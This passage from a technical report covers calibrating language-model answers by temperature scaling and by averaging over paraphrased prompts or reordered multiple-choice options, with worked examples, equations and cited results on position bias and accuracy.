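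In the true-or-false example, $T = 0.5$ turns the underconfident 0.8 into 0.94 and leaves 0.5 unchanged, which restores perfect calibration. It also lowers the Brier score further, from 0.131 to 0.118.

Rahaman and Thiery compared the two orders on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The Brier scores are sums over all classes.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
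| Single networks | 70.8% | 9.8% | 0.411 |
| Average of those networks | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.308 |
| Single networks, each with its own temperature | 70.8% | 2.1% | 0.396 |
| Average of the scaled networks | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.331 |
| Average first, then one temperature | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.303 |

Averaging well-calibrated networks raised their ECE from 2.1% to 13.2%, which was worse than without calibration. Fitting the temperature after averaging gave the best Brier score. The resulting ECE of 3.4% was still slightly higher than a single scaled network's, but the averaged networks classified far more images correctly.

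Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, reached the same advice with a slightly different procedure. They divided every network's logits by one shared temperature before averaging, but chose that temperature by how well the average performed. This worked about as well as scaling the finished average. They preferred a shared temperature to a separate one for each network, though the improvements were often modest, and on one of four tasks, classifying chemical compounds, the shared temperature could make ECE worse. Scaling the finished average has the advantage that it can't change the answer, whereas scaling before averaging sometimes does. With the log rule, a shared temperature gives the same result whether it is applied before or after averaging.

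The best temperature for an average is usually lower than the best temperature for a single prompt, because averaging already removes some of the confidence. In Rahaman and Thiery's experiments, the best temperature for the average was always below 1, which sharpened it. An overconfident chat model may still need a temperature above 1 after averaging. A practitioner should fit the temperature to the average itself, and refit it after changing the number or kind of variants.

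### Paraphrases and temperature scaling on a language model

In *Calibrating Black Box LLMs with Prompt Variations*, Hua, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) tested text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model trained with human feedback. They used 100 multiple-choice questions from each of nine sets, covering subjects such as law, physics, logic and common misconceptions. The model paraphrased each question and answered every version. The researchers then averaged the option probabilities across versions and applied a temperature to the average.

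| Method | ECE | Brier | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 0.141 | 0.32 | 64% |
| Paraphrases, averaged | 0.116 | 0.27 | 62% |
| Temperature scaling alone | 0.090 | 0.22 | 64% |
| Paraphrases, then temperature scaling | 0.039 | 0.21 | 62% |

Temperature scaling alone improved calibration more than paraphrasing alone, and it needed only one run per question. Combining the two gave by far the lowest ECE, but the Brier score barely fell, from 0.22 to 0.21. The paraphrases also lowered accuracy by two points overall and by seven on the nutrition questions, so some of them probably changed the question's meaning.

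The ECE of 0.039 comes from pooling all 900 questions, so overconfidence on one set can offset underconfidence on another. When ECE was computed separately for each of the nine sets, it averaged 0.057 with both methods and 0.089 with temperature scaling alone. The paraphrases still helped, but less than in the pooled results. With both methods, ECE was highest on the misconceptions questions (0.122) and the logic questions (0.109). With only 100 questions per set, chance alone produces some calibration error.

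On the marketing questions, where there was little overconfidence to remove, averaging over paraphrases raised ECE from 0.037 with the original wording to 0.047. Temperature scaling alone lowered it to 0.024, while the two together left it at 0.037. Accuracy also fell from 85% to 81%, so averaging may not be the only cause of the higher ECE, and 100 questions are too few to tell.

Hua and colleagues give the formula for temperature scaling but not the temperatures they used or the questions they fitted them on. If they fitted one temperature to the same 900 questions they used for the test, the results are slightly too good. If they fitted a separate temperature to each set of 100, the bias is larger. It is also unclear whether the averaged and unaveraged probabilities each had their own temperature, which a fair comparison needs. Their ECE counts the probability of every option, including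 those the model rejected, so it is not comparable with an ECE computed only on the chosen answers. The study is good evidence that the two methods can complement each other, but not that a practitioner should expect an ECE of 0.039.

### What disagreement between prompts measures

An averaged probability of 0.5 can arise in two ways. The model may give 0.5 under every prompt, or it may give 1 under half of them and 0 under the rest. Entropy separates these cases. The entropy of a set of probabilities is

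$$H(p) = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$$

It is zero when one option has all the probability and, with two options, reaches its maximum of one bit at 0.5 each. The entropy of the average splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k)}_{\text{mean entropy per prompt}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \sum_j p_{kj}\log_2\frac{p_{kj}}{\bar p_j}}_{\text{disagreement between prompts}}$$

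The second part, the disagreement between prompts, is zero when all prompts give the same probabilities and positive otherwise. The earlier predictions of 0.9 and 0.3 average 0.6, which has an entropy of 0.971 bits. The two predictions have entropies of 0.469 and 0.881 bits, with a mean of 0.675, so the disagreement is 0.296 bits. The average has an entropy of 1 bit both when the two prompts each give 0.5 and when one gives 1 and the other 0, but the disagreement is 0 bits in the first case and 1 bit in the second.

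Fredsgaard and Schmidt use the second part, disagreement, to measure the diversity of an ensemble. Many researchers go further and interpret the two parts as different kinds of uncertainty. They treat mean entropy as aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the question itself, such as an ambiguity that no knowledge could resolve. They treat disagreement as epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model doesn't know.

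A good argument supports the second half of this reading. If the prompts are equivalent, the question hasn't changed, so disagreement between their answers must be a fault in the model. Someone who knew the answer would give it under any wording, and someone facing a truly ambiguous question would find it equally ambiguous each time.

*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) offers some support from experiments with paraphrases, though it measures uncertainty by the variance of answer embeddings, not by entropy. With more paraphrases, the share of uncertainty attributed to epistemic sources contributed more to calibration, and the aleatoric share contributed less.

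But a lack of disagreement between wordings doesn't show that the model has learned the right answer. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia gives Sydney and Canberra 0.5 each under every wording. Disagreement is zero, so the split assigns the full one bit of uncertainty to the question, even though the question has exactly one right answer and all the uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. A model that has learned a wrong answer is a worse case, because it may give Sydney 0.99 under every wording, and then both parts of the split are close to zero.

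The idea that disagreement measures a model's ignorance comes from ensembles of separately trained networks, which can learn different things from the same data and so disagree where the data leave room for doubt. Rewording a prompt changes only the input to a single network. The resulting disagreement measures how sensitive that network is to wording, and it depends on the variants as well as the model. Paraphrases that change the wording more generally produce more disagreement, even though what the model has learned stays the same.

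Weng and colleagues provide the best data for testing the claim. For each pairing of model and benchmark, they sorted the inputs by how much the "unsafe" probability varied across the 15 templates. In all 14 pairings, the 10% of inputs with the most variation had a higher error rate than the 10% with the least. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on the second benchmark, the error rates were 53% for the most variable inputs and 15% for the least variable.

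Part of that difference is arithmetic, because on a task with two labels, different answers to the same input can't all be right. In that model's high-variation group, an average of 38% of the prompts were in the minority on each input, so at least 38% of the answers had to be wrong regardless of the model's ability. The low-variation groups are more informative. On the most stable tenth of Gemma's inputs from the same benchmark, its answers almost never varied between prompts, yet 30% of them were wrong, and measuring disagreement could not have revealed those errors.

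A fairer test is whether disagreement between prompts predicts errors in the averaged answer. Weng and colleagues held the averaged predictions fixed, discarded the most uncertain inputs and measured the error rate on the rest. They judged uncertainty by the standard deviation across prompts, by the entropy of the average, or by how close a single selected prompt's prediction was to 0.5. Over the range from half of the inputs kept to all of them, the entropy of the average gave the lowest error rate in 11 of 14 pairings and the standard deviation in two. The standard deviation did better when they discarded few inputs, but it was not the sole leader on any of their ten summary measures.

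With two labels, ranking by the entropy of the average is the same as ranking by the averaged confidence. On this evidence, disagreement is a poor replacement for that confidence when deciding which answers to trust, but it is more useful for finding questions to inspect by hand. When one paraphrase gives 0.95 and another gives 0.10, either the model is unstable on that question or one of the paraphrases differs in meaning, and reading the two side by side will often show which.

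## Why reordering the options suits multiple-choice questions

Reordering the options almost never changes what a question asks, whereas paraphrasing it can. If the question asks what a radiator gives off, the correct answer is "heat" whether that option is listed first or last. So if a model changes its answer when the options are reordered, at least one of its answers is wrong.

The answers also form a short, fixed list. Four options have only 24 possible orders, so a practitioner can choose a few in which each option appears in each position equally often. A bias towards one position then affects all the options equally. Nobody can list all the ways to ask a question, so paraphrases can't be balanced in the same way. If a model does worse with formal phrasing, for example, ten paraphrases may all be formal and have the same problem.

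Combining the results from different orders takes no judgement. If the third option is labelled A in one order and the model gives A a probability of 0.6, a script assigns 0.6 to the third option. With free-form answers, someone must first decide whether two phrases mean the same thing. A script can also write the reordered prompts, so the only extra work is running the model more times.

Reordering the options exposes only errors that depend on their order, so it misses errors where a model has firmly learned a wrong answer and will choose it in any position.

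### Position preference

The radiator question comes from Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*. They gave it to Phi-3-mini, a small open model, with the options heat, light, solar and electrical. The model answered A, which was correct. They then rotated the options so that "electrical", "solar" and "light" each appeared at A in turn, and the model still answered A every time. This is position preference, a tendency to choose a position or its letter regardless of which option is there.

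The model's probabilities still favoured the right answer, "heat", when averaged over all four orders. In the three orders that moved "heat" away from A, it had probabilities of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32, and the option at A had almost all the rest. Each wrong option had a high probability only in the order that put it at A, so its average was lower.

*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) showed how much this can distort a test score by moving the right answer to the same position in every MMLU question. Llama-30B's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 68.2% with the right answers at A and fell to 41.2% with them at D. An instruction-tuned version of Falcon-40B showed the opposite pattern, scoring 38.3% at A and 69.1% at D. *SCOPE* (2025) also found that the favoured position depends on the model. On four-option questions, ChatGPT and Llama models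 tended to choose the first option, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to choose the last.

A practitioner can often spot a model's strong preference for one answer letter by counting how often it chooses each letter. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a question-answering system whose 84% accuracy looked unremarkable, but which had answered D on 22 of 50 questions.

Newer models change their answers less often when the options are reordered. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, rotated the options of 1,140 MMLU questions. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer on 54.7% of them, compared with 20.3% for GPT-4.1 mini and 22.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

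Even those figures may overstate the effect of order, because commercial models can give different answers to an identical prompt. Ok and colleagues therefore asked three closed models the same questions twice in one order, then compared how often the answers changed with how often they changed between orders. GPT-6.1 Sol changed its answer on 1.7% of questions when the order stayed the same and 1.6% when it changed, while GPT-5.6 Terra did so on 6.2% and 6.7%. Reordering clearly mattered more than repetition only for GPT-6 Luna, at 16.8% and 21.0%. This check is worth running first on any recent commercial model, because if repeating the prompt changes as many answers as reordering the options, there may be little position preference left to remove.

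### The letter or the place

In an ordinary prompt, option A always comes first, so a model that favours A could be responding to the letter or its position. Two studies from 2023 reached different conclusions about which one causes the preference.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, attributed the effect of reordering to the options' positions. They tested GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, using the correct answers to pick the most helpful or most harmful order for each question. On a set of commonsense questions, this raised GPT-4's accuracy from 84.3% to 94.6% or lowered it to 71.7%. No single fixed order would have so large an effect. They conjectured that position affects the choice when a model is unsure between its top two or three options. For example, one question whose answer changed with the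 order asked what most items in retail stores are even when they are on sale, and its options included both "overpriced" and "expensive".

Zheng and colleagues objected that this study did not separate the effect of an option's letter from the effect of its position. They tried to separate the two in GPT-3.5 Turbo, measuring how much its accuracy varied with the position of the right answer. On MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 percentage points. It was still 5.1 when they shuffled the letters, so that B might label the first option, but fell to 1.0 when they removed the letters and asked for the option's text. They concluded that the letters were the main cause and that position had a real but irregular effect.

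The second test is weaker than it looks because removing the letters also changes the task, as the model now has to write out an option. The result also did not hold everywhere. Llama-30B still had a pronounced preference without letters, and in two Llama 2 models the preference grew slightly on two of the three benchmarks.

Later work has not settled whether models favour an option for its position or its letter. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested models on the options of legal questions and found that their preference depended first on position and second on the letter. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), models wrote multiple-choice questions instead of answering them, and they put the right answer first more often when the options had no letters. *ABCD* (2026) suggests that a label can also bias the choice on its own, as "X" may do because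 it often marks a wrong answer.

Another explanation is that models link letters to options poorly. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2023), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, called the ability to make this link symbol binding and found that it varied greatly between models. GPT-3 answered A when A was pizza, and still answered A after they reversed the list and A became French beans. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, attributed the preference that remains after fine-tuning mainly to weak binding, and reduced it with a training method that strengthens binding. The number of options in the training questions also affects the preference. In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026), models trained on two-option questions chose A and B too often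 when given ten options, while models trained on ten-option questions spread their answers more evenly.

Both causes probably exist, in shares that depend on the model and the task. The dispute hardly matters for permutation averaging, which asks the question under several option orders and averages each option's probability over them. The letters stay in alphabetical order while the option texts move, so each option appears in every place, with that place's letter. The cause matters more for other remedies. For example, removing the letters will not help a model that favours the first place.

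### Why averaging cancels the preference

Suppose the model has a content score $c_j$ for each option, which reflects what the option says, and a factor $b_r$ for each position, which reflects only where it stands. The probability of option $j$ under order $k$ is proportional to their product:

$$p_{kj} = \frac{c_j\, b_{r_k(j)}}{Z_k}$$

Here $r_k(j)$ is the position of option $j$ in order $k$, and $Z_k$ is the total that makes the probabilities in that order sum to one. Zheng and colleagues use the same model, in which the position factor covers both the option's letter and its place.

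Now take the $K$ cyclic orders of $K$ options. These are the rotations of the list, and each option occupies each position exactly once. Taking logarithms and averaging over them gives

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_{kj} = \log c_j + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{r} \log b_r - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log Z_k$$

The last two terms are the same for every option, so they disappear when one rescales the results to sum to one. What remains is the content score, with no trace of the position factors. (Averaging by letter instead of by option isolates the position factors, which cheaper corrections exploit.)

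In this example, four options have content scores of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and the model strongly favours A, with position factors of 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15. The table lists each option's probability under the four cyclic orders.

| Order, from A to D | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 2, 3, 4, 1 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
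| 3, 4, 1, 2 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| 4, 1, 2, 3 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Mean probability | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Mean log-probability, rescaled | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

In a single run, the model would give option 1 a confidence of 0.79 if that option came first, but would choose option 2 or 3 if one of those came first instead. Averaging the log-probabilities across orderings recovers the content scores exactly.

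The mean probability comes close but is too flat, because $Z_k$ differs between orders. It is 0.35 when the strongest option is at A and 0.19 when the weakest is. Dividing by the larger total shrinks the boost that the strongest option gets from being at A. The flattening gets worse as the model's preference for A grows. If the model always gave A a probability of one, every option would average 0.25.

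The example also shows why position matters most in close calls. Standing at A instead of elsewhere multiplies an option's odds by 0.55/0.15, or about 3.7. That is enough to overturn option 1's lead of 2.5 to 1 over option 2, but not its lead of 5 to 1 over option 4. Real models show the same pattern. In *Bits or permutations?*, by Khan, L and Misri (2026), the flip rate, the share of pairs of orders under which the model chooses different options, was 0.72 on the questions where a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters was least decided between its top two options. On those where it was most decided, the rate was zero. (Part of this is built in, because a small push changes a close decision.)

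Real models follow the product rule only roughly. If it held exactly, averaging log-probabilities over the rotations of a list would give the same answer as averaging over the rotations of the reversed list. Khan and colleagues ran both sets of rotations on the 0.6-billion-parameter model with its weights rounded to 4 bits. The two sets chose different options on 27% of questions with mean log-probabilities, 31% with mean probabilities, and 33% with majority votes. The model with unrounded weights did better, but with mean probabilities the two sets still disagreed on 19% of questions, and on 15% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model from the same family.

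Averaging log-probabilities left the least disagreement in all eight settings where rounding had not destroyed the model's ability to answer, though the three rules were about equally accurate. The log rule is therefore worth trying in place of the plain mean on a full set of rotations, provided no probability is close to zero. Neither rule calibrates the content scores, because a model can be overconfident about an option's content as well as its position.

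### All orders, rotations or random orders

The cancellation requires only that every option appear in every position equally often. Using all possible orders meets this requirement, but their number grows quickly, from 24 for four options to 120 for five and about 3.6 million for ten. Using only the cyclic orders also meets it, with just one run per option. Robinson and colleagues note that the developers of a model called Atlas were already summing predictions over the cyclic orders in 2022.

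Random orders place each option in each position equally often only on average. For a question with four options, four independently drawn orders leave a 32% chance that a given option never appears in position A, and ten orders still leave a 6% chance. An option that never appears in a favoured position ends up with too low a probability.

Averaging over rotations does not cancel every effect of order, because moving the first option to the end leaves the others in the same order. With four options, option 2 comes directly after option 1 in three of the four rotations. In the fourth, option 2 comes first and option 1 last. If a model tends to choose whichever of two similar options it reads first, option 1 benefits three times and option 2 once. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found signs of such effects. On five-option questions, position affected GPT-4's choice between its two leading options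 most when the likelier one came first and the other last, and least when they were next to each other near the top.

| Set of orders for four options | Runs | Is every option in every position equally often? | Does each of any two options come first equally often? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order and its reversal | 2 | No | Yes |
| Four random orders | 4 | Only on average | Only on average |
| Cyclic orders | 4 | Yes | No |
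| 1243, 2314, 3421, 4132 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Cyclic orders and their reversals | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| All orders | 24 | Yes | Yes |

The set in the fourth row takes no more compute than the rotations and also balances which option comes first, so in theory it is at least as good. The practical gain may be small, because Zheng and colleagues found that other sets of orders that pair each option with each letter once removed about as much bias as rotations did.

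Running the options in one order and then in reverse takes only two runs, but it cancels only part of a position preference. Reversal swaps A with D and B with C, so each option gets the average of two mirrored positions. This exactly cancels a preference that declines steadily from A to D, but not a preference for A alone, because each end option is at A in one of the runs and the middle options never are. With the position factors from the example, averaging the log-probabilities still multiplies an end option's odds by 1.9, compared with 3.7 for an option at A in a single run. In the models that Ok and colleagues studied, about half of the typical preference remained after this pairing.

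No small set of orders finds every unstable question. Ok and colleagues ran some of their models under all 24 orders. On average, the models' answers changed on 38% of questions across the four rotations and on 47% across all 24 orders. Of the questions whose answers were stable under rotation, about one in ten had answers that changed under another balanced set of four orders. Checking that a model gives the same answer under all four rotations is therefore a useful but limited test.

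### One bias score made of two factors

A common way to measure position preference is to count how often a model chooses each letter and take the standard deviation of the shares. Ok and colleagues showed that, over a balanced set of orders, this score is exactly the product of two factors. The first is the share of questions on which the answer changes. They call it the flip rate, but this report calls it the unstable share, $u$, because it counts questions rather than pairs of orders. The second, which they call the positional skew, is how unevenly the answers to those questions are spread across the letters.

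The proof is short. If a model chooses the same option under every rotation, that option visits A, B, C and D once each, so the question adds equally to all four letters. Only unstable questions can make the totals uneven. Let $f_r$ be the share of all answers that fall on letter $r$, and $g_r$ the share among unstable questions alone. Then

$$f_r = (1-u)\frac{1}{K} + u\,g_r \quad\text{and so}\quad \text{sd}(f) = u \times \text{sd}(g)$$

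For example, suppose reordering the options changes one model's answer on 20% of questions, and on those questions it picks A 55% of the time and each other letter 15% of the time. Reordering changes a second model's answer on 60% of questions, but on those it picks A only 35% of the time and each other letter about 22% of the time. Both models pick A 31% of the time overall and each other letter 23% of the time, so they get the same bias score of 0.035. But option order makes three times as many of the second model's answers unreliable.

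Hanna and Feng also found that models with little position bias can still change many of their answers, although they measured bias by how much accuracy varied with the position of the right answer, not by letter counts. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy barely varied (a standard deviation of 0.4 points), but it changed its answer on more than a fifth of MMLU questions. Telling Llama 3.1 8B to reason before answering cut the standard deviation from 5.6 to 0.8 points, but the model still changed its answer on 53% of questions. A low bias score therefore doesn't show that a single run can be trusted.

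Across the 41 open models and 12 benchmarks that Ok and colleagues tested, the share of unstable questions falls as accuracy rises, with a rank correlation of −0.95. This is partly because every unstable question produces at least one wrong answer, but the link also holds where accuracy doesn't limit that share. The skew, by contrast, mostly reflects the model's preference for particular letters.

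Remedies also act on different factors. Estimating the letter preference and dividing it out mainly lowered the skew. The answers to 3.5% of questions stopped changing between orders, but the answers to another 2.7% started to change. Multiplying each option's probabilities under an order and its reversal mainly lowered the unstable share, as 15.9% of questions became stable and 0.9% became unstable. Accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points, but the share of questions with the same wrong answer under every rotation rose by 6.2 points. About two in five of the newly stable questions settled on a wrong option, usually one the model had already chosen most often.

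Stability is a poor measure of success for permutation averaging. Averaging over one fixed set of orders gives a single answer per question, so the answer can't change from one order in that set to another, even if it is wrong. A fairer test of stability compares the averages from two separate sets of orders, as Khan and colleagues did. Checking whether the stable answers are right requires labelled questions.

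### Questions whose options cannot move freely

Reordering can change the meaning of options that depend on their place in the list. The most common is "all of the above", which refers to nothing when it is option A and leaves out D when it is option C. Hanna and Feng found an option of this kind in 78 of their 1,140 MMLU questions, or about 7%. It was the right answer to 41 of these questions, and in 37 of those 41 it was option D.

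That habit of question writers can also look like position preference. In one test, Hanna and Feng had GPT-4.1 mini score each option without seeing the others, which rules out position preference. Its accuracy on questions whose right answer was D was 77.4%, and it rose to 82.6% when they excluded those whose right answer was an option of this kind. The difference came from these options, which a model cannot judge properly without seeing the rest.

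The best remedy is to rewrite the option as "all of the other options" or "none of the other options", which keeps its meaning in any position. Another is to keep the option last and rotate the rest, but then its position factor never cancels. With the factors from the earlier example, it would always get 0.15, while the other three options would each get a geometric mean of 0.23 across A, B and C. Its probability relative to the others would then be about a third lower than its content score warrants.

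Options that name other letters, such as "both A and C", are more dangerous because they still look sensible after a rotation, even though the letters now refer to different options and the right answer may have become wrong. Replacing the letters with the text they stand for ("both heat and light") solves this. A script could update the letters instead, but it would have to tell the letter A from the word "a" at the start of an option. Rotation can also break references in the question itself to an option's letter or position. Roman numerals are usually harmless, because "I and II only" normally refers to statements in the question, which do not move.

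Numbers, dates and ratings usually appear in order of size. Rotating 10, 20, 30 and 40 leaves the right answer unchanged, so the symmetry holds in principle. But a list that runs 30, 40, 10, 20 looks unusual, and a model may handle it worse than a sorted one. If accuracy on labelled questions drops for such lists, ascending and descending order are the two safe variants. Using only an order and its reversal will leave part of the position preference in place.

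Before rotating the options, it is worth searching them for "above", "below", "both", "neither", "previous" and single capital letters, and reading the matches. If an option is hard to rewrite, the practitioner can keep the original order for that question and vary the instruction template instead.

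## How many option orders to run and what they gain

Running all four rotations of a four-option question takes four times as much compute as running it once. Khan and colleagues measured the benefit of the extra runs for two small open models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, which have 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. They used 300 questions from each of four benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge (easier and harder school science questions), and HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a text. Each model answered all 1,200 questions in eight orders: the four rotations of the original list and the four of the reversed list.

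Averaging each option's probability over four rotations raised accuracy from 49.4% to 54.8% for the smaller model and from 67.4% to 71.2% for the larger one. ECE fell from 0.182 to 0.032 for the smaller model and from 0.240 to 0.084 for the larger one.

Accuracy rose most on questions that were moderately hard for the model. On ARC-Easy, the smaller model went from 65.0% to 74.2%, while the larger one went only from 85.4% to 87.7%. On MMLU, the smaller model started at 39.8% and gained only 2.5 points. Averaging over orders can't help when a model has almost no information about the answer, and it changes little when the model already gives the right answer in most orders.

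### One question in four orders

One ARC-Easy question asks which items would be most useful at home during a power failure, and the right answer is flashlights and extra batteries. Qwen3-0.6B, with its weights stored at the usual 16 bits each, chose the flashlights in all four rotations of the answer options. Khan and colleagues then rounded the weights to 4 bits, which shrinks a model but makes it less accurate. The rounded model chose position A in every rotation, so it picked each option exactly once.

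A majority vote would therefore have ended in a four-way tie. The flashlights still had the highest average probability, at 0.38 against 0.24 for the next option, just as "heat" did in the radiator example.

Khan and colleagues selected this question using a rule that required the averaged answer to be right, so the example illustrates how averaging works but not how often it succeeds. Across all questions, the 4-bit model chose A in 78% of its runs, and averaging raised its accuracy from 35.1% to 47.8%.

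### How much of the gain is only lower confidence

The table compares a single order with the average of four. (Three of the averaged accuracies differ by 0.1 points from those above because the paper's accuracy and calibration results differ slightly.)

| Model and weights | Mean confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, 16-bit | 67.6% → 57.9% | 49.4% → 54.7% | 0.182 → 0.032 | 0.687 → 0.721 |
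| 0.6B, 4-bit | 68.3% → 39.1% | 35.1% → 47.7% | 0.332 → 0.087 | 0.560 → 0.658 |
| 1.7B, 16-bit | 91.4% → 79.7% | 67.4% → 71.3% | 0.240 → 0.084 | 0.777 → 0.796 |
| 1.7B, 4-bit | 90.2% → 74.8% | 61.8% → 66.7% | 0.284 → 0.086 | 0.750 → 0.782 |

With 16-bit weights, the 1.7B model's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.240 with a single option order and by 0.084 after averaging. The gap narrowed by 0.156, of which 0.117 came from lower confidence and 0.039 from higher accuracy. For the 0.6B model, it narrowed by 0.150, with 0.097 from lower confidence and 0.053 from higher accuracy.

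So about two-thirds to three-quarters of the improvement came from lower confidence, which temperature scaling could also have produced from a single run. Khan and colleagues report no temperature-scaled results or Brier scores, so their ECE figures don't show that four orders are better than one order with a fitted temperature. The higher accuracy is stronger evidence that the extra runs help, because temperature scaling cannot change an answer. AUROC also rose, but only by 0.034 and 0.019 at 16 bits, and part of that may come from scoring a different set of answers.

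Averaging can overshoot. It took the 4-bit 0.6B model from severe overconfidence to underconfidence, with a mean confidence of 39.1% and an accuracy of 47.7%. This model strongly prefers one letter, which makes the plain mean too flat. ECE doesn't show the change of direction because it measures only the size of each gap, so it helps to compare mean confidence with accuracy after averaging. A model like this one would need a temperature below 1.

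### What each added order brings

Part of the return on extra orders follows from arithmetic. Suppose an option's probability has variance $\sigma^2$ across the $K$ rotations, and a practitioner averages $m$ of them chosen at random. That average still varies around the average of all $K$, with variance

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{K-m}{m(K-1)}$$

This remaining variance is the part of the Brier score improvement that the practitioner has not yet collected. The expected share already collected is therefore

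$$\frac{1 - 1/m}{1 - 1/K}$$

for any model. With four options, two rotations give two-thirds of the full set's improvement and three give eight-ninths. With ten options, two rotations give 56% and five give 89%. The formula covers the Brier score summed over the options, but not accuracy or ECE.

Khan and colleagues' accuracy results depend on how strongly the model prefers a letter. In the table, the percentage in brackets is how often averaging over rotations of the original option list gave a different answer from averaging over the same number of rotations of the reversed list.

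| Orders averaged | 0.6B, 6-bit | 0.6B, 4-bit | 1.7B, 6-bit | 1.7B, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.2% (40%) | 35.1% (64%) | 68.3% (26%) | 61.8% (34%) |
| 2 | 53.6% (31%) | 40.4% (55%) | 70.6% (20%) | 64.8% (27%) |
| 3 | 54.9% (25%) | 44.5% (44%) | 71.4% (17%) | 65.6% (23%) |
| 4 | 55.9% (20%) | 47.8% (31%) | 72.0% (14%) | 66.8% (19%) |

With 6-bit weights, the second order added more than two points to each model's accuracy, and the fourth added one point or less. Results were similar at 16 bits, where the second order accounted for 3.5 points of the smaller model's 5.3-point gain and 3.2 points of the larger model's 3.8-point gain. The 4-bit 0.6B model improved almost as much with the fourth order as with the third. Each new rotation moves another option into the position the model favours, and only the full set of rotations cancels that preference.

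Four rotations still leave a good deal of instability. At 16 bits, they cut disagreement from 42% to 19% of questions for the smaller model and from 28% to 15% for the larger one.

### Rotations, random orders and second sets

The best choice of orders seems to depend on the number of options. In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter decision model. It writes no text and returns a probability for every listed option in one run. They took the model's average accuracy and subtracted the share of questions it got right every time they repeated the test with different orders. Across seven sets of tasks, this gap was 10.4 points without averaging. Averaging over two, four or eight random orders cut it to 7.0, 5.0 and 3.5 points, respectively. Average accuracy rose only from 67.9% to 68.7% with eight orders.

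On MMLU, where questions have four options, four rotations left a gap of 2.5 points, about as good as eight random orders (2.7) and better than four (4.3). Random orders did better on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with up to ten options, where eight of them left a gap of 7.8 points and a full set of rotations left 8.7. Liu and colleagues suspect that rotations do worse there because they mostly keep the same options next to each other.

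An experiment in *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) supports the idea that an option's neighbours affect the model's answer. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B questions with 20 options and rearranged only those it had effectively ruled out, so the serious candidates kept their original positions and letters. This changed 15.3% of the answers, nearly as many as the 17.8% changed by shuffling the whole list.

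A second set of rotations that starts from a different order can therefore help. Four options have 24 orders, which form six such sets. Zhang (2026), in *IJev*, ran up to 20 rounds of rotations on five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Each round ranked the options by their average probabilities, corrected for letter preference, and the next round started from that ranking.

Averaging the rounds improved calibration substantially over a single set of rotations in nearly every test, while accuracy stayed about the same. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-1.7B scored 33.2% either way, and Qwen3-4B scored 46.4% with one set and 46.0% with 20 rounds. Calibration can therefore keep improving after accuracy has stopped, but the procedure can take 80 runs for a four-option question, so few practitioners would use it in full.

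*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) found the same pattern with multiple-choice questions made from school mathematics problems. Averaging over more orderings, from one to eight, steadily improved ECE and the Brier score while accuracy stayed near 43%, so anyone choosing the number of orderings by accuracy alone would use too few.

### Combination rules and agreement between orders

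The rule for combining answers across orders made little difference to accuracy. Khan and colleagues tested four orders with 4-bit weights. Averaging log-probabilities was 0.5 points more accurate than majority voting for the 0.6B model and 0.2 points more accurate for the 1.7B model. The differences from the plain mean were 0.1 and 0.0 points. The confidence intervals for all four differences include zero. Averaging log-probabilities left the least disagreement between the two sets of rotations, but the paper reports ECE only for the plain mean, so it is unclear which rule calibrates best.

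They also tested agreement as a confidence signal, measured as the share of the four orders that gave the same answer as their averaged probabilities. With 16-bit weights, agreement had an AUROC of 0.705 for the smaller model and 0.795 for the larger, compared with 0.721 and 0.796 for the averaged probability. Agreement therefore offered no advantage when the probabilities were available, but it is close enough to be useful when a service doesn't provide them.

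For the 0.6B model damaged by 4-bit quantization, confidence from a single option order had an AUROC of 0.560, barely above chance. Agreement across orders was more informative, with an AUROC of 0.650.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) shows that this signal is useful but limited in a larger model, Qwen3-14B. On MMLU questions where the model's usual answer changed with the option order, only about 44% of answers were right, but its stated confidence averaged 0.85. Reordering revealed uncertainty that the stated confidence did not reflect. On questions where the model gave the same wrong answer in every order, every confidence measure the researchers tried stayed between 0.65 and 0.89, and running more orders would not have revealed those errors.

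### More orders or more precise weights

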